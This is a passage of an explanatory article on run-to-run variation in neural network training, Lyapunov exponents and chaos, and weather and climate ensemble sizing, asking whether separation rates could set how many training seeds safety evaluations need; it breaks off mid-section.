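# Differences between training runs as sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and whether Lyapunov-style rates can set the number of seeds for safety evaluations

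## Why do identical training recipes give different models, and what has chaos to do with it?

Training a neural network sets its weights, the many adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Two training runs can follow the same recipe (the same data, architecture, optimiser and settings) and still end with different weights. The runs may differ only in the seed, the number from which the software generates a run's random choices, or in a rounding error in the last digit of a sum. The two models often do about equally well on general benchmarks but can still behave differently on particular inputs, including those that safety testers care about.

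Chaos theory is the study of systems in which tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Lyapunov exponents measure the average exponential rate at which two almost identical trajectories separate. Training resembles such a system, at least superficially, so a measured rate of separation might help evaluators decide how many runs of a recipe to test before they make a safety claim about it.

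### Training as a repeated map

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly those predictions fit the training text, and it is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually followed. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way downhill:

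θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the step size. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would take far too long, so developers compute it on a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and draw a new one for the next step. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Each mini-batch gives a noisy estimate of the full-dataset gradient.

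Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, uses general text. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many developers now add a stage between the two, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a middle ground used for purposes such as adding domains or handling longer texts. The open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through pretraining, midtraining and long-context extension, followed by supervised fine-tuning (imitating example answers), preference tuning (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. Each later stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) that the previous stage produced, so a difference that enters early passes into all the stages that follow.

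Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, treat the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on as a trajectory through the space of all possible weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write the randomness into the same picture. In slightly simplified notation:

θₜ₊₁ = F(θₜ, ξₜ)

The map F is one training step, and ξₜ is everything random about that step: which examples were in the batch, any random changes to them, and the rounding behaviour of the hardware. (Common optimisers also keep running averages of past gradients, so the full state passed between steps is the weights plus those averages.) A training run applies F repeatedly, often tens of thousands of times or more.

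If someone fixes the sequence of ξ's in advance, the final weights depend only on the initial ones. Training is then a deterministic dynamical system, the kind for which the basic theory of chaos was developed. Two runs have shared noise if they use the same random batches in the same order. Kwok and colleagues copy a partly trained network, nudge the weights of one copy, and train both copies with shared noise, so any gap at the end must come from the nudge and from what training did to it. Ordinary runs with different seeds have independent noise. They separate partly because different batches push them in different directions at every step, so the distance between them combines this effect with that of their different initial weights.

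### What differs between two runs

In 2022 Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, sorted the causes into those that come from the design of the algorithm and those that come from the tools that execute it. The main ones are these:

- Initial weights. Training has to start somewhere, and developers start it from random numbers.
- Data order. Shuffling decides which examples share a batch and when each batch arrives.
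- Random operations inside training. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step. Image models often also train on randomly cropped or recoloured pictures.
- Rounding. Graphics processors (GPUs) may add up the same numbers in a different order on each run.

A seed controls the first three but not the fourth. What a seed covers also varies between studies. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used DataDecide, a public suite of language models in which one pretraining seed sets both the initial weights and the data order. They trained without dropout, and their post-training seed changes only the order of the examples. The same seed also produces different random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, the report on a language model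 they built so that outsiders could replay any training step exactly.

Rounding alone can make accuracy vary by an amount comparable to the other three sources, which are algorithmic. Zhuang and colleagues trained image classifiers ten times with every source active, ten times with only the algorithmic sources, and ten times with only rounding. For one mid-sized network on a 100-class image task, trained on one type of GPU, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.25 percentage points with every source active, 0.14 with only the algorithmic sources and 0.28 with only rounding. On an older type of GPU, it was 0.26 with only the algorithmic sources and 0.17 with only rounding. Ten runs are too few to rank the sources. The researchers concluded that controlling some sources while leaving others free does little to reduce the uncertainty.

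### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three. Adding 1230 and 4 gives 1234, which it rounds to 1230. Now take the sum 1230 + 4 + 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4 becomes 1230 + 4, and then 1230.
- 1230 + (4 + 4) becomes 1230 + 8 = 1238, which rounds to 1240.

The same numbers can give different sums when added in a different order, because rounding happens after every addition. Real formats keep more digits, but the effect remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme case, in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The post also reports 102 different results from adding the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders.

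None of this would make two runs differ if the order of addition stayed fixed, but on a GPU the order can vary. Thousands of small processing units work in parallel, and some programs let each unit add its contribution to a running total as soon as it finishes (an "atomic add"), so the order depends on which units finish first. The forward pass, which computes a language model's predictions, typically involves no atomic adds. The variation arises mostly in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation of a widely used machine-learning library, the fast routines for attention (the operation by which a language model relates tokens to one another) are by default deterministic in the forward pass but nondeterministic in the backward pass. Only training needs the backward pass, so this variation mainly affects training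 runs.

Developers can make training deterministic. Zhuang and colleagues found in 2022 that this could add as much as 746% to the running time, depending on the network and the hardware. That figure is now a poor guide to the slowdown a large developer would face, since *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese model, describes deterministic routines for training with "minimal performance overhead". Determinism in this sense guarantees the same result only on the same machine with the same software. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish it from bitwise reproducibility, where different kinds of hardware produce results that are identical to the last bit. To achieve that, they had to fix, among other things, the order of every sum and whether a multiplication followed by an addition is rounded once or twice.

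Last-digit differences can grow large during training. Chang and colleagues started three runs of a one-billion-parameter language model (each parameter is one weight) from identical weights, with the same seed, code and settings. After one step, the runs already differed in almost every block of weights, by about 2.5 parts in a million of the weights' overall size. The training log, which records the loss to four digits, showed no difference until between step 7 and step 26. By step 100, the gap between the weights was about 2% of their overall size, some 7,600 times the gap after step 1. The researchers also continued a same-seed rerun through all 69,369 steps, and it ended 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed did.

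This observation prompts the comparison with chaos, but it doesn't show that the gap grew exponentially, because many kinds of growth could turn a gap at step 1 into a larger one at step 100.

### What a safety evaluation measures

A safety evaluation runs a model on a set of prompts and scores the answers. The score might be the share of harmful requests the model complies with, or the share of harmless ones it refuses (over-refusal). *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tracks both, because training that improves one can worsen the other.

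Chang and colleagues ran a typical test, using 3,212 jailbreak prompts, each of which puts a harmful request in wording meant to get past the model's safety training. A model answers each prompt 20 times, and a second model, the judge, labels each answer as a refusal or not. The share of non-refusals is the model's vulnerability on that prompt, and the average over prompts is its overall score. The judge introduced a large error here. Its labels gave an average vulnerability of 0.528, which fell to 0.278 after an audit of the labels. Training more seeds would not correct this kind of bias, because it affects every model's score.

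Randomness enters such a score in three layers.

The outermost level is the pretraining run. Another run of the same recipe gives a different base model, and occasionally a broken one. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight small language models differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differ only by seed, and in two of them the loss shot upward. That paper uses "diverge" for this rise in loss, not for two trajectories moving apart. A developer would notice and discard failures like these, so the harder cases for safety are the runs that look equally healthy.

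In post-training, training the same base model on the same examples in a different order gives a different finished model. Rounding also changes the result. In short tests, Chang and colleagues repeated post-training with the same base model and seed, and the losses began to differ at the third step.

The last layer of variation comes from sampling answers from the finished model. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so it may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. If a model complies half the time, a rate estimated from 20 answers has a standard error of about 0.11. Always picking the most probable token should remove this randomness, but in practice it may not. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this method on finished models with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With 16-bit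 numbers, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. They attribute the effect to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines gives a better explanation for models served to many users at once: the number of requests processed together changes with the load, which changes the order in which numbers are added.

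For a recipe's score, then, a simple model is

score = recipe average + pretraining deviation + post-training deviation + sampling deviation

The variance of the first two deviations is between-run variance, and that of the last is sampling variance. Collecting more answers from one model shrinks only the sampling variance. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared the two kinds of variation in image generators by training 25 copies of one recipe and scoring each copy's picture quality on ten separate draws of images. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as redrawing did. Safety scores need their own measurements. Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks work depends much more on the pretraining run than on the post-training run.

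### The proposal in four steps

The layers also differ enormously in price. For the one-billion-parameter models of Chang and colleagues, generating and judging one model's answers took about 2 hours of GPU time, post-training about 30, and repeating the pretraining about 745. Evaluators can afford many answers, a few post-training runs and hardly any pretraining runs. A rate of separation, by contrast, might be measurable in the first few hundred steps. If it could stand in for full runs, the saving would be large. The reasoning would go like this:

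1. Measure how fast nearby runs separate. Train copies that differ by a tiny amount and fit a rate λ to the distance between them, d(t) ≈ d(0)·e^(λt).
2. Infer from that rate how far apart full runs end.
3. Infer from the final distance how much a safety score varies between runs.
4. Compute from that variance how many seeds a given safety claim needs.

This chain is an analogy that still needs to be tested, not an established method. Step 4 is ordinary statistics once the between-run variance is known, so the novelty and most of the risk are in the first three steps.

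Each of those steps is open to doubt. On the first, Jiménez-González and colleagues did see a clear exponential phase, but in small networks trained without mini-batches and at unusually high learning rates. Kwok and colleagues looked for exponential growth in the distance between weights and did not find it. The same-seed rerun described above casts doubt on the second step, because it began with a rounding error and ended nearly as far from the original as a run that began from unrelated weights. If the starting gap makes so little difference to the final one, the speed of the early separation may not make much difference either. The third step is doubtful because distance between weights is an imperfect guide to behaviour. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, can move the weights a long way without changing any of the model's answers.

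## What does a Lyapunov exponent measure?

The proposal starts from a rate λ, which chaos theory defines exactly under conditions that a training run may not meet. The simplest case is a deterministic map f, applied repeatedly, that turns one number x into another.

Such a map has sensitive dependence on initial conditions if there is some fixed distance, say 0.1, such that every neighbourhood of any starting point, however small, contains another point whose trajectory is more than 0.1 away at some later time. Skokos (2008) points out in *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation*, a survey of the theory, that not every nearby point has to separate in this way.

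This definition leaves out how fast the gap grows. Two cars driving at slightly different constant speeds along an endless road also end up far apart, but the gap grows by the same amount every hour. In a chaotic system, a tiny gap grows, on average, by the same factor every unit of time. The Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of that factor.

### The average stretch

Take two starting points, x₀ and x₀ + δ₀, where δ₀ is tiny. After one step the gap is about f′(x₀)·δ₀, because the slope f′ is the factor by which the map stretches a short interval around x₀. The next step multiplies the gap by f′(x₁), and so on. After n steps:

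|δₙ| ≈ |f′(x₀)| · |f′(x₁)| · … · |f′(xₙ₋₁)| · |δ₀|

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives the average per step. The Lyapunov exponent is the limit of this average as n grows without end:

λ = lim (1/n) · ( ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)| )

The average must use logarithms because the stretches multiply. If one step stretches the gap by a factor of 4 and the next shrinks it by a factor of 4, the gap returns to its original size. The logarithms of the two factors average to zero, but the factors themselves, 4 and 1/4, average to more than 2. If λ is positive, tiny gaps grow like e^(λn). If it is negative, they shrink, and neighbouring trajectories merge.

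### A worked example: the logistic map

The logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) keeps any number between 0 and 1 within that range. Its slope is 4 − 8x, so the stretch depends strongly on position. A trajectory that starts at 0.3 begins like this:

| Step | x before the step | Stretch in this step | Total growth of a tiny gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3000 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 0.8400 | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| 3 | 0.5376 | 0.30 | 1.31 |
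| 4 | 0.9943 | 3.95 | 5.18 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 3.82 | 19.8 |

The gap shrank in the third step. It shrinks whenever x lies between 0.375 and 0.625, where a typical trajectory spends about 16% of its steps.

A change of variable gives the long-run average exactly. If x = sin²φ, then 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²φ cos²φ = sin²(2φ), so each step doubles the angle φ and any small gap between two angles. Converting the gap from φ back to x multiplies it by a factor that depends on the current position but doesn't accumulate from step to step, so the factor disappears from the long-run average. The exponent is therefore ln 2, or about 0.693 per step.

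A gap of 10⁻¹⁰ that doubles at each step reaches about 0.1 after 30 steps, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. A gap a thousand times smaller, 10⁻¹³, takes only about 10 more steps to reach the same size, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. A computer that stores x to 16 digits can follow a trajectory of this map for about 50 steps before rounding errors reach the first decimal place.

### The prediction horizon and saturation

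The same arithmetic works for any exponent. If a gap δ grows as δ·e^(λt), it reaches a tolerance Δ when δ·e^(λt) = Δ. Solving for t gives the prediction horizon:

t = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)

The horizon depends on the starting error only through its logarithm, so for the logistic map, each extra correct digit at the start extends the horizon by 3.3 steps, no matter how many digits were already correct. The factor 1/λ is the time a gap takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), which here is 1.44 steps. Skokos calls this the Lyapunov time, but ChaosBook's *Geometry of chaos* (2012), the opening part of an online graduate textbook, uses the same name for the whole horizon, up to the point where the error is as large as the system.

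The derivation assumes that the gap stays tiny, so the formula strictly holds only when δ and Δ are both infinitesimal (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026, *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*). In a simple system it is a good approximation while the gap is much smaller than the region in which the trajectories move, but it fails badly after that. For the logistic map with a starting gap of 10⁻¹⁰, exponential growth would make the gap 110 after 40 steps, but all the points lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can't exceed 1.

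The distance between the two trajectories saturates once they are as far apart as two unrelated ones. From then on, it fluctuates around a fixed average, which is 4/π², or about 0.41, for the logistic map. A pair that started 10⁻¹³ apart reaches this level only 10 steps later than a pair that started 10⁻¹⁰ apart.

The exponent does not determine the saturation level either. The map x → x(3 − 4x)² triples the angle φ, whereas the logistic map doubles it. Its exponent is ln 3, so gaps grow faster than in the logistic map. But its typical trajectories visit each part of the interval just as often as those of the logistic map, so unrelated points are again 0.41 apart on average. In these two maps, a higher rate makes gaps saturate sooner but at the same level, which is a problem for the second step of the proposal, where the final distance between runs is inferred from the rate at which they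 separate.

### Many dimensions

A network has one coordinate for every weight, so a single slope is no longer enough. The Jacobian matrix J takes its place. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which output coordinate i changes per unit change in input coordinate j. (For a gradient step, the Jacobian depends on the learning rate and the curvature of the loss.) A tiny displacement w from the trajectory becomes J(x₀)w after one step, J(x₁)J(x₀)w after two, and so on. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run growth rate of its length:

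λ₁ = lim (1/t) · ln( ‖J(xₜ₋₁) ⋯ J(x₁) J(x₀) w‖ / ‖w‖ )

In more than one dimension, a displacement can grow in some directions while it shrinks in others. A standard example maps a point (x, y) in the unit square to (2x + y, x + y) and keeps only the fractional parts. Its Jacobian is the same everywhere, so each step multiplies lengths by 2.618 in one direction and by 0.382 in the other, turning a tiny circle into an ellipse. The two exponents are the natural logarithms of these factors, +0.962 and −0.962.

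A system with d coordinates has d exponents, some of which may be equal. The list of them from largest to smallest is its Lyapunov spectrum. Their sum is the rate at which small volumes grow, which is zero in the example because the map preserves area.

In practice, a displacement eventually grows at the rate set by the largest exponent. A displacement in a random direction almost certainly has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and that component eventually outgrows the rest. Skokos notes that even a displacement chosen to avoid this direction ends up growing at the largest rate, because rounding errors in the computation introduce a component in that direction.

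A small disturbance to a chaotic system can shrink before it grows. Valadão and colleagues disturbed a simplified model of turbulence only at its smallest scales, where viscosity damps motion. The disturbance first shrank, in some cases by several orders of magnitude, and reached its minimum after about 8.5 times the model's shortest characteristic time before growing exponentially. Measuring only the early period would have given a negative rate for a chaotic system.

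### What Oseledets' theorem guarantees

It isn't obvious that these limits exist, because the average stretch could keep drifting up and down forever. *A multiplicative ergodic theorem* (Oseledets, 1968), the foundational result in the subject, gives conditions under which the limit exists for almost every starting point and every direction of displacement, and takes at most d different values.

The main condition is an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that the map leaves unchanged. If you draw a million starting points from it and apply the map to each, the new points have the same distribution. For the logistic map, this distribution is densest near 0 and 1. The version of the theorem in Skokos also requires that the map can be run backwards. The logistic map can't be, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84. *Multiplicative Ergodic Theorems*, a set of lecture notes,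 gives a version without that requirement. It requires that the logarithm of the largest possible stretch have a finite average, and that the invariant measure be ergodic, meaning that the system does not split into separate parts that trajectories never move between. Almost all starting points then share the same exponents.

"Almost" allows for exceptions of probability zero. In the logistic map, a trajectory that starts at exactly 0 stays there, where the map's slope is 4, so its exponent is ln 4. If a trajectory starts at exactly 0.5, the map's slope is zero at the first step, so the exponent is minus infinity.

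Training fits these conditions poorly. A run has finitely many steps, while the theorem concerns infinite time and gives no general rate at which the averages settle. Many developers also change the learning rate during a run, which changes the map, so there may be no distribution that every step leaves unchanged. Random mini-batches are a lesser obstacle because the theory also covers maps drawn at random. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes SGD in this form.

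### Estimating exponents

The most direct method follows two trajectories. Left alone, the gap between them soon saturates, so the experimenter has to keep resetting it, a technique usually credited to Benettin and colleagues:

1. Start a reference trajectory and a copy at a tiny distance d₀ from it.
2. Run both for a few steps and record the factor α by which the gap has grown.
3. Move the copy back to distance d₀ from the reference trajectory, keeping the direction of the gap.
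4. Repeat many times. The exponent is the sum of all the values of ln α divided by the total number of steps.

Rescaling must preserve the gap's direction because the gap gradually turns towards the direction of fastest growth. d₀ must be small enough that growth stays proportional to the gap, but large enough that rounding errors don't obscure it. ChaosBook's *Lyapunov exponents* calls choosing the point at which to rescale "a dark art". If the system's equations are known, this choice is unnecessary, because one can multiply a displacement vector by the Jacobians directly and rescale it only to keep the numbers within the computer's range.

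Computing several exponents requires several displacement vectors, but these all turn towards the fastest-growing direction until they are numerically indistinguishable. The standard remedy is to apply QR decomposition every few steps, which factors the matrix of stretched vectors into a product QR. The columns of Q are new vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and R is a triangular matrix whose diagonal entries show how much each vector grew after removing its components along the earlier ones. The algorithm then continues with the columns of Q. Averaging the logarithms of the first diagonal entry gives λ₁, averaging those of the second gives λ₂, and so on. For a network with a billion weights, each vector has a billion entries, so only the first few exponents are practical to compute.

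Each of these methods stops at some finite time t, so it yields a **finite-time Lyapunov exponent**, (1/t)·ln(d(t)/d(0)) for a gap that is still tiny. Its value depends on where the trajectory starts. The five steps in the table give 0.60 per step instead of 0.69. Over 10 steps of the logistic map, estimates from different random starting points have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and over 100 steps about 0.013. Skokos gives a general approximation for the estimate, λ + (b + z(t))/t, where b is a constant and z(t) is noise with zero mean.

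The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Lyapunov Exponent* notes that several textbook chaotic systems, including the Lorenz model of convection, have regions where all small gaps between trajectories shrink for as long as the trajectories stay there. It argues that the infinite-time exponent therefore gives little information about how a particular finite error will grow, and that the time an error takes to double is often a more useful measure. That seems right for short forecasts. The objection is weaker against an average over many starting points, provided that one reports the spread as well.

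The measured growth depends on the averaging method. If the gap grows 100-fold in one pair of runs and stays the same in another, the average gap grows about 50-fold, but averaging the logarithms gives a typical growth of 10-fold. Valadão and colleagues average the logarithms because the fastest-growing pairs would otherwise dominate the result.

A finite-time exponent can also be positive when the true exponent is zero. The gap between the two cars grows in proportion to t, so the estimate behaves like (ln t)/t, which is about 0.046 at t = 100 and 0.007 at t = 1,000. It approaches zero but stays positive at any finite time. A weakly chaotic system looks the same at first, and the smaller its exponent, the longer it takes to distinguish from a system whose exponent is zero. One of Skokos's examples has an exponent of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷.

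Chang and colleagues measured a 7,600-fold growth in the gap between same-seed reruns over the first 100 steps, which corresponds to a finite-time exponent of 0.09 per step. But growth in proportion to t^1.94 fits the same two numbers exactly, and the long-run exponent would then be zero. Telling exponential from power-law growth requires the whole curve. On a plot of the logarithm of the gap against time, exponential growth is a straight line, while power-law growth is a curve that keeps flattening.

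Finite-time estimates also depend on how one measures distance, but the infinite-time exponent does not. In a space with finitely many dimensions, two measures of length differ by at most a constant factor, and the effect of that factor on the exponent shrinks to zero as t grows. With many dimensions and few steps, the effect can be large. For a billion weights, the Euclidean length of a displacement can be anywhere from 1 to about 31,600 times its largest single entry. Switching between these two measures could in principle change a 100-step estimate by up to 0.10 per step, which is more than the value of 0.09 above. ChaosBook calls the dependence on a choice of distance the deep problem with Lyapunov exponents, and questions whether they help to predict anything one would want to observe, though it describes this as a minority view.

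**Finite-size exponents.** For gaps that are not tiny, Aurell, Boffetta and colleagues introduced a different quantity in *Predictability in the large*. Choose a gap size δ and a modest growth factor r, such as 2. Measure how long gaps of size δ take to reach rδ, and average this time over many trials. The finite-size Lyapunov exponent is

λ(δ) = ln r / (average time to grow from δ to rδ)

For very small δ, λ(δ) equals the ordinary largest exponent. In a simple system like the logistic map, it stays close to that value as δ increases and then drops to zero near saturation. Turbulence, by contrast, has many scales of motion. Small eddies turn over much faster than large ones, so the ordinary exponent describes only the smallest and fastest motions. For larger gaps, λ(δ) falls in proportion to 1/δ².

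When the growth rate depends on the size of the gap, the horizon, or the time needed to grow from δ to Δ, is the integral of 1/(λ(s)·s) over all gap sizes s in between. If λ(s) = C/s², with C constant, the integral is (Δ² − δ²)/(2C). If the starting error δ is a tenth of the tolerance Δ, the horizon is 99% of the formula's maximum, and making the error a thousand times smaller adds only the last 1%. (Below the size of the smallest eddies, ordinary exponential growth returns, but real measurements are seldom that precise.) A rate measured with tiny gaps can therefore be correct but irrelevant to gaps of the size that matters. Valadão and colleagues add that λ(δ), like the finite-time exponent, can depend on the choice of distance.

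### Why a positive exponent is not enough for chaos

The map x → 2x has the same exponent as the logistic map, ln 2, and also has sensitive dependence on initial conditions, but it is easy to predict. Every trajectory except the one at zero goes to infinity, and a 1% error in the starting value is still a 1% error after a thousand steps.

Trajectories of the logistic map, by contrast, stay between 0 and 1. The map stretches the interval and folds it back onto itself, so points that were far apart repeatedly come close together and separate again. ChaosBook illustrates this with a frictionless game of pinball. Between three discs, balls that start almost together can bounce in an enormous number of different sequences. With one or two discs, their paths also separate, but they never meet again. Chaos in the technical sense requires this mixing as well as a positive exponent.

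Even a bounded trajectory can have a positive exponent without being chaotic. In the logistic map, a trajectory that starts at exactly 0.75 never moves, although the slope there is −2, which gives an exponent of ln 2. Nearby trajectories move away from it, so Skokos would call it unstable. The exponent describes what happens to those neighbours, so identifying chaos also requires looking at where the trajectory itself goes.

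Gradient descent can behave either way. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) studied it without mini-batches, on losses with a broad overall shape covered in fine ripples. With a very small learning rate, the weights settled at a minimum. At intermediate rates they wandered chaotically within a bounded region, and at still higher rates they generally grew without bound.

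## How do weather and climate forecasters decide how many runs they need?

For decades, forecasters have run chaotic models many times from slightly different starting conditions. They have had to work out how quickly the runs separate and how many are worth the computing time. In most of their work, the number of runs depends little on how quickly they separate.

### Lorenz's rounding error

Around 1960, Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, was simulating weather with a model of 12 variables. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from an earlier printout, which gave only three decimal places. Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* gives the example of 0.506127 shortened to 0.506. The computer then simulated about two months of weather. Lorenz recalled, in an account quoted in *Chaos at fifty* (Motter and Campbell, 2013), that the differences from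 the original run doubled about every four days until all resemblance disappeared in the second month.

The figures are consistent, since a gap of 0.000127 takes about 12 doublings to reach 0.5, or 48 days at four days per doubling. The exponent is (ln 2)/4, or 0.17 per day. Three more correct digits would have delayed the failure by only about 40 days.

The growth rate therefore determines how far ahead a forecast is useful, through the horizon formula. In *Data assimilation for chaotic dynamics*, Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues (2020) consider a forecast useful until its error is as large as the natural variability of the quantity being forecast. In 1963, Lorenz could not tell whether forecasts of the real atmosphere would reach this limit after days or centuries. Because the atmosphere has motions of many sizes, an error's doubling time depends on how large the error already is, as in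 turbulence.

Lorenz's two runs were equally representative of the model's weather. Motter and Campbell explain this by shadowing, which means that for a set stretch of time, a run with rounding errors stays close to an exact trajectory from a slightly different start. Forecasters use this by running an ensemble, a set of runs (members) from slightly different starts, and calculating probabilities from it. If 15 of 50 members produce rain, the forecast chance of rain is about 30%.

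### What extra members add to a weather forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had used 50 ensemble members since December 1996 when one of its scientists, Leutbecher (2017), asked why the number was 50 in *Ensemble size*. He answered in a 2019 study, and his summary of it, *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, focuses on how forecast scores change with the number of members, M.

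A common score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the members x₁, …, x_M with the value y that later occurred. Lower is better:

CRPS = (average of |xᵢ − y|) − ½ · (average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs i, j)

Suppose the ensemble is reliable, meaning that the real outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Let g be the expected distance between two independent draws. The first average then has expected value g. The second runs over M² pairs, but M of these pair a member with itself and contribute zero, so its expected value is g(1 − 1/M). The expected score is

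g − ½g(1 − 1/M) = ½g(1 + 1/M)

An infinite ensemble would score ½g. An ensemble of 50 members scores 2% worse than that and one of 100 scores 1% worse, so doubling from 50 to 100 improves the score by only about 1%. Cutting from 50 to 20 worsens it by about 3%. Faster error growth makes g larger at a given lead time, but g cancels out of these percentages. Real ensembles are not perfectly reliable, but Leutbecher found that the rule held reasonably well for ECMWF forecasts of the upper air outside the tropics, with up to 200 members.

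By the same algebra, leaving the self-pairs out of the second average makes the expected score ½g for any M of at least 2. Forecasters call this a fair score, and it requires members to be exchangeable, so that no member differs systematically from the others. Leaving out the self-pairs removes the bias of a small ensemble but not its noise, which researchers reduce by averaging over many forecasts. Leutbecher concluded that scientists testing changes to a forecasting system could work faster with fewer than ten members, even though users of the forecasts could benefit from more than 50.

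Larger ensembles most benefit users who care about unlikely events. An event with a 2% chance has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of 50 members. Craig, Tempest and colleagues (2023) examined a 1,000-member forecast in *Convergence of forecast probabilities with increasing ensemble size*. They found that sampling error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, but that rare events need a larger n.

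Operational systems used up to 100 members in 2024, according to Mahesh (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*. Ensembles of 1,000 to 10,000 members require too much computation with traditional physics-based models, but machine-learned weather models make them practical. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, used a machine-learned model to run 7,424 members from each day of summer 2023, mainly to study and forecast extreme weather.

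Error growth did influence how they chose the starting points. They used bred vectors, which are small disturbances that point in directions where errors grow quickly, and which forecasters produce much as in Benettin's method. They also used several checkpoints that they had trained independently from scratch, so that differences between training runs would add variety to the ensemble and represent uncertainty about the weather model itself.

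### Climate ensembles, where the start no longer matters

In a short forecast, the growth rate can still indirectly affect how many members are needed. Until the spread among members saturates, each doubling of it quadruples the number needed to estimate their average to the same absolute accuracy.

Climate ensembles are usually beyond that point. *How large does a large ensemble need to be?* (Milinski, Maher and Olonscheck, 2020) uses a 2,000-year simulation of the pre-industrial climate and 200 simulations of the years 1850 to 2005, all from one climate model. The 200 members started from different years of the long simulation, so their weather was unrelated from the start. All had the same greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. Their average estimates the forced response, the part of the climate's behaviour that these outside influences cause. The differences between members are internal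 variability.

To find how many simulations were needed, the researchers drew 1,000 random subsets of each size and compared their results with a reference value from the full set. The table shows about how many simulations the subsets needed to stay within a given percentage of the reference.

| Quantity | Within 15% | Within 10% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming trend, 1920–2005 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
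| Global cooling after the 1883 Krakatoa eruption | more than 50 | 100 | probably more than 150 |
| Strength of El Niño variability over a century | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Temperature variability in the central United States over a century | 1 | 10 or fewer | 10 |
| Change in the variability of Arctic sea ice | 50 | more than 50 | more than 50 |

The warming trend needs few members because it is large compared with internal variability. The Krakatoa cooling needs more because it was only 0.34 °C, measured between two single years, and an individual member can show warming instead. Changes in variability are the hardest to measure because they require two estimates of variability, each with its own error. The number of members also depends on the location and the acceptable error. Estimating the forced response in monthly temperature to within 0.1 °C takes 10 to 30 members over the tropical ocean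 but more than 50 over most land. If an error of 0.5 °C is acceptable, fewer than ten are enough except over land at high latitudes.

All these numbers are for the same climate model, and its errors grow at the same rate whichever quantity someone asks about, so that rate can't explain why one question needs a single member and another needs more than 150.

Milinski and colleagues turn their method into a general procedure in which researchers define the question, choose an acceptable error, draw subsets of existing simulations, and find the smallest subset size that meets the target. They warn that if the answer is more than half the number of available runs, it is probably too low, and this applies equally to training runs. Large subsets share many runs with the full set, so they agree with it automatically. For a simple average, a subset of n out of N runs has a typical error of σ√(1/n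 − 1/N) relative to the full set, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. The error relative to the true average is σ/√n. At n = N/2 the apparent error is 29% too small, and at n = N it is zero, so a study with 50 runs can't show that 50 are enough.

### The exception: tracking one true trajectory

Lyapunov exponents set a minimum number of runs in data assimilation, which combines a model with incomplete, noisy observations to estimate a system's current state. Weather forecasters need this estimate to start a forecast.

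The classical method, the Kalman filter, keeps a best estimate of the state and a covariance matrix describing its uncertainty in each direction. It runs the model forward to the next observation, then adjusts the estimate, making larger corrections where the uncertainty is greater. A weather model can have a billion variables, so the matrix would have 10¹⁸ entries. The ensemble Kalman filter avoids storing this matrix by doing a modest number of runs and using their spread to represent the uncertainty.

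The minimum number follows in four steps:

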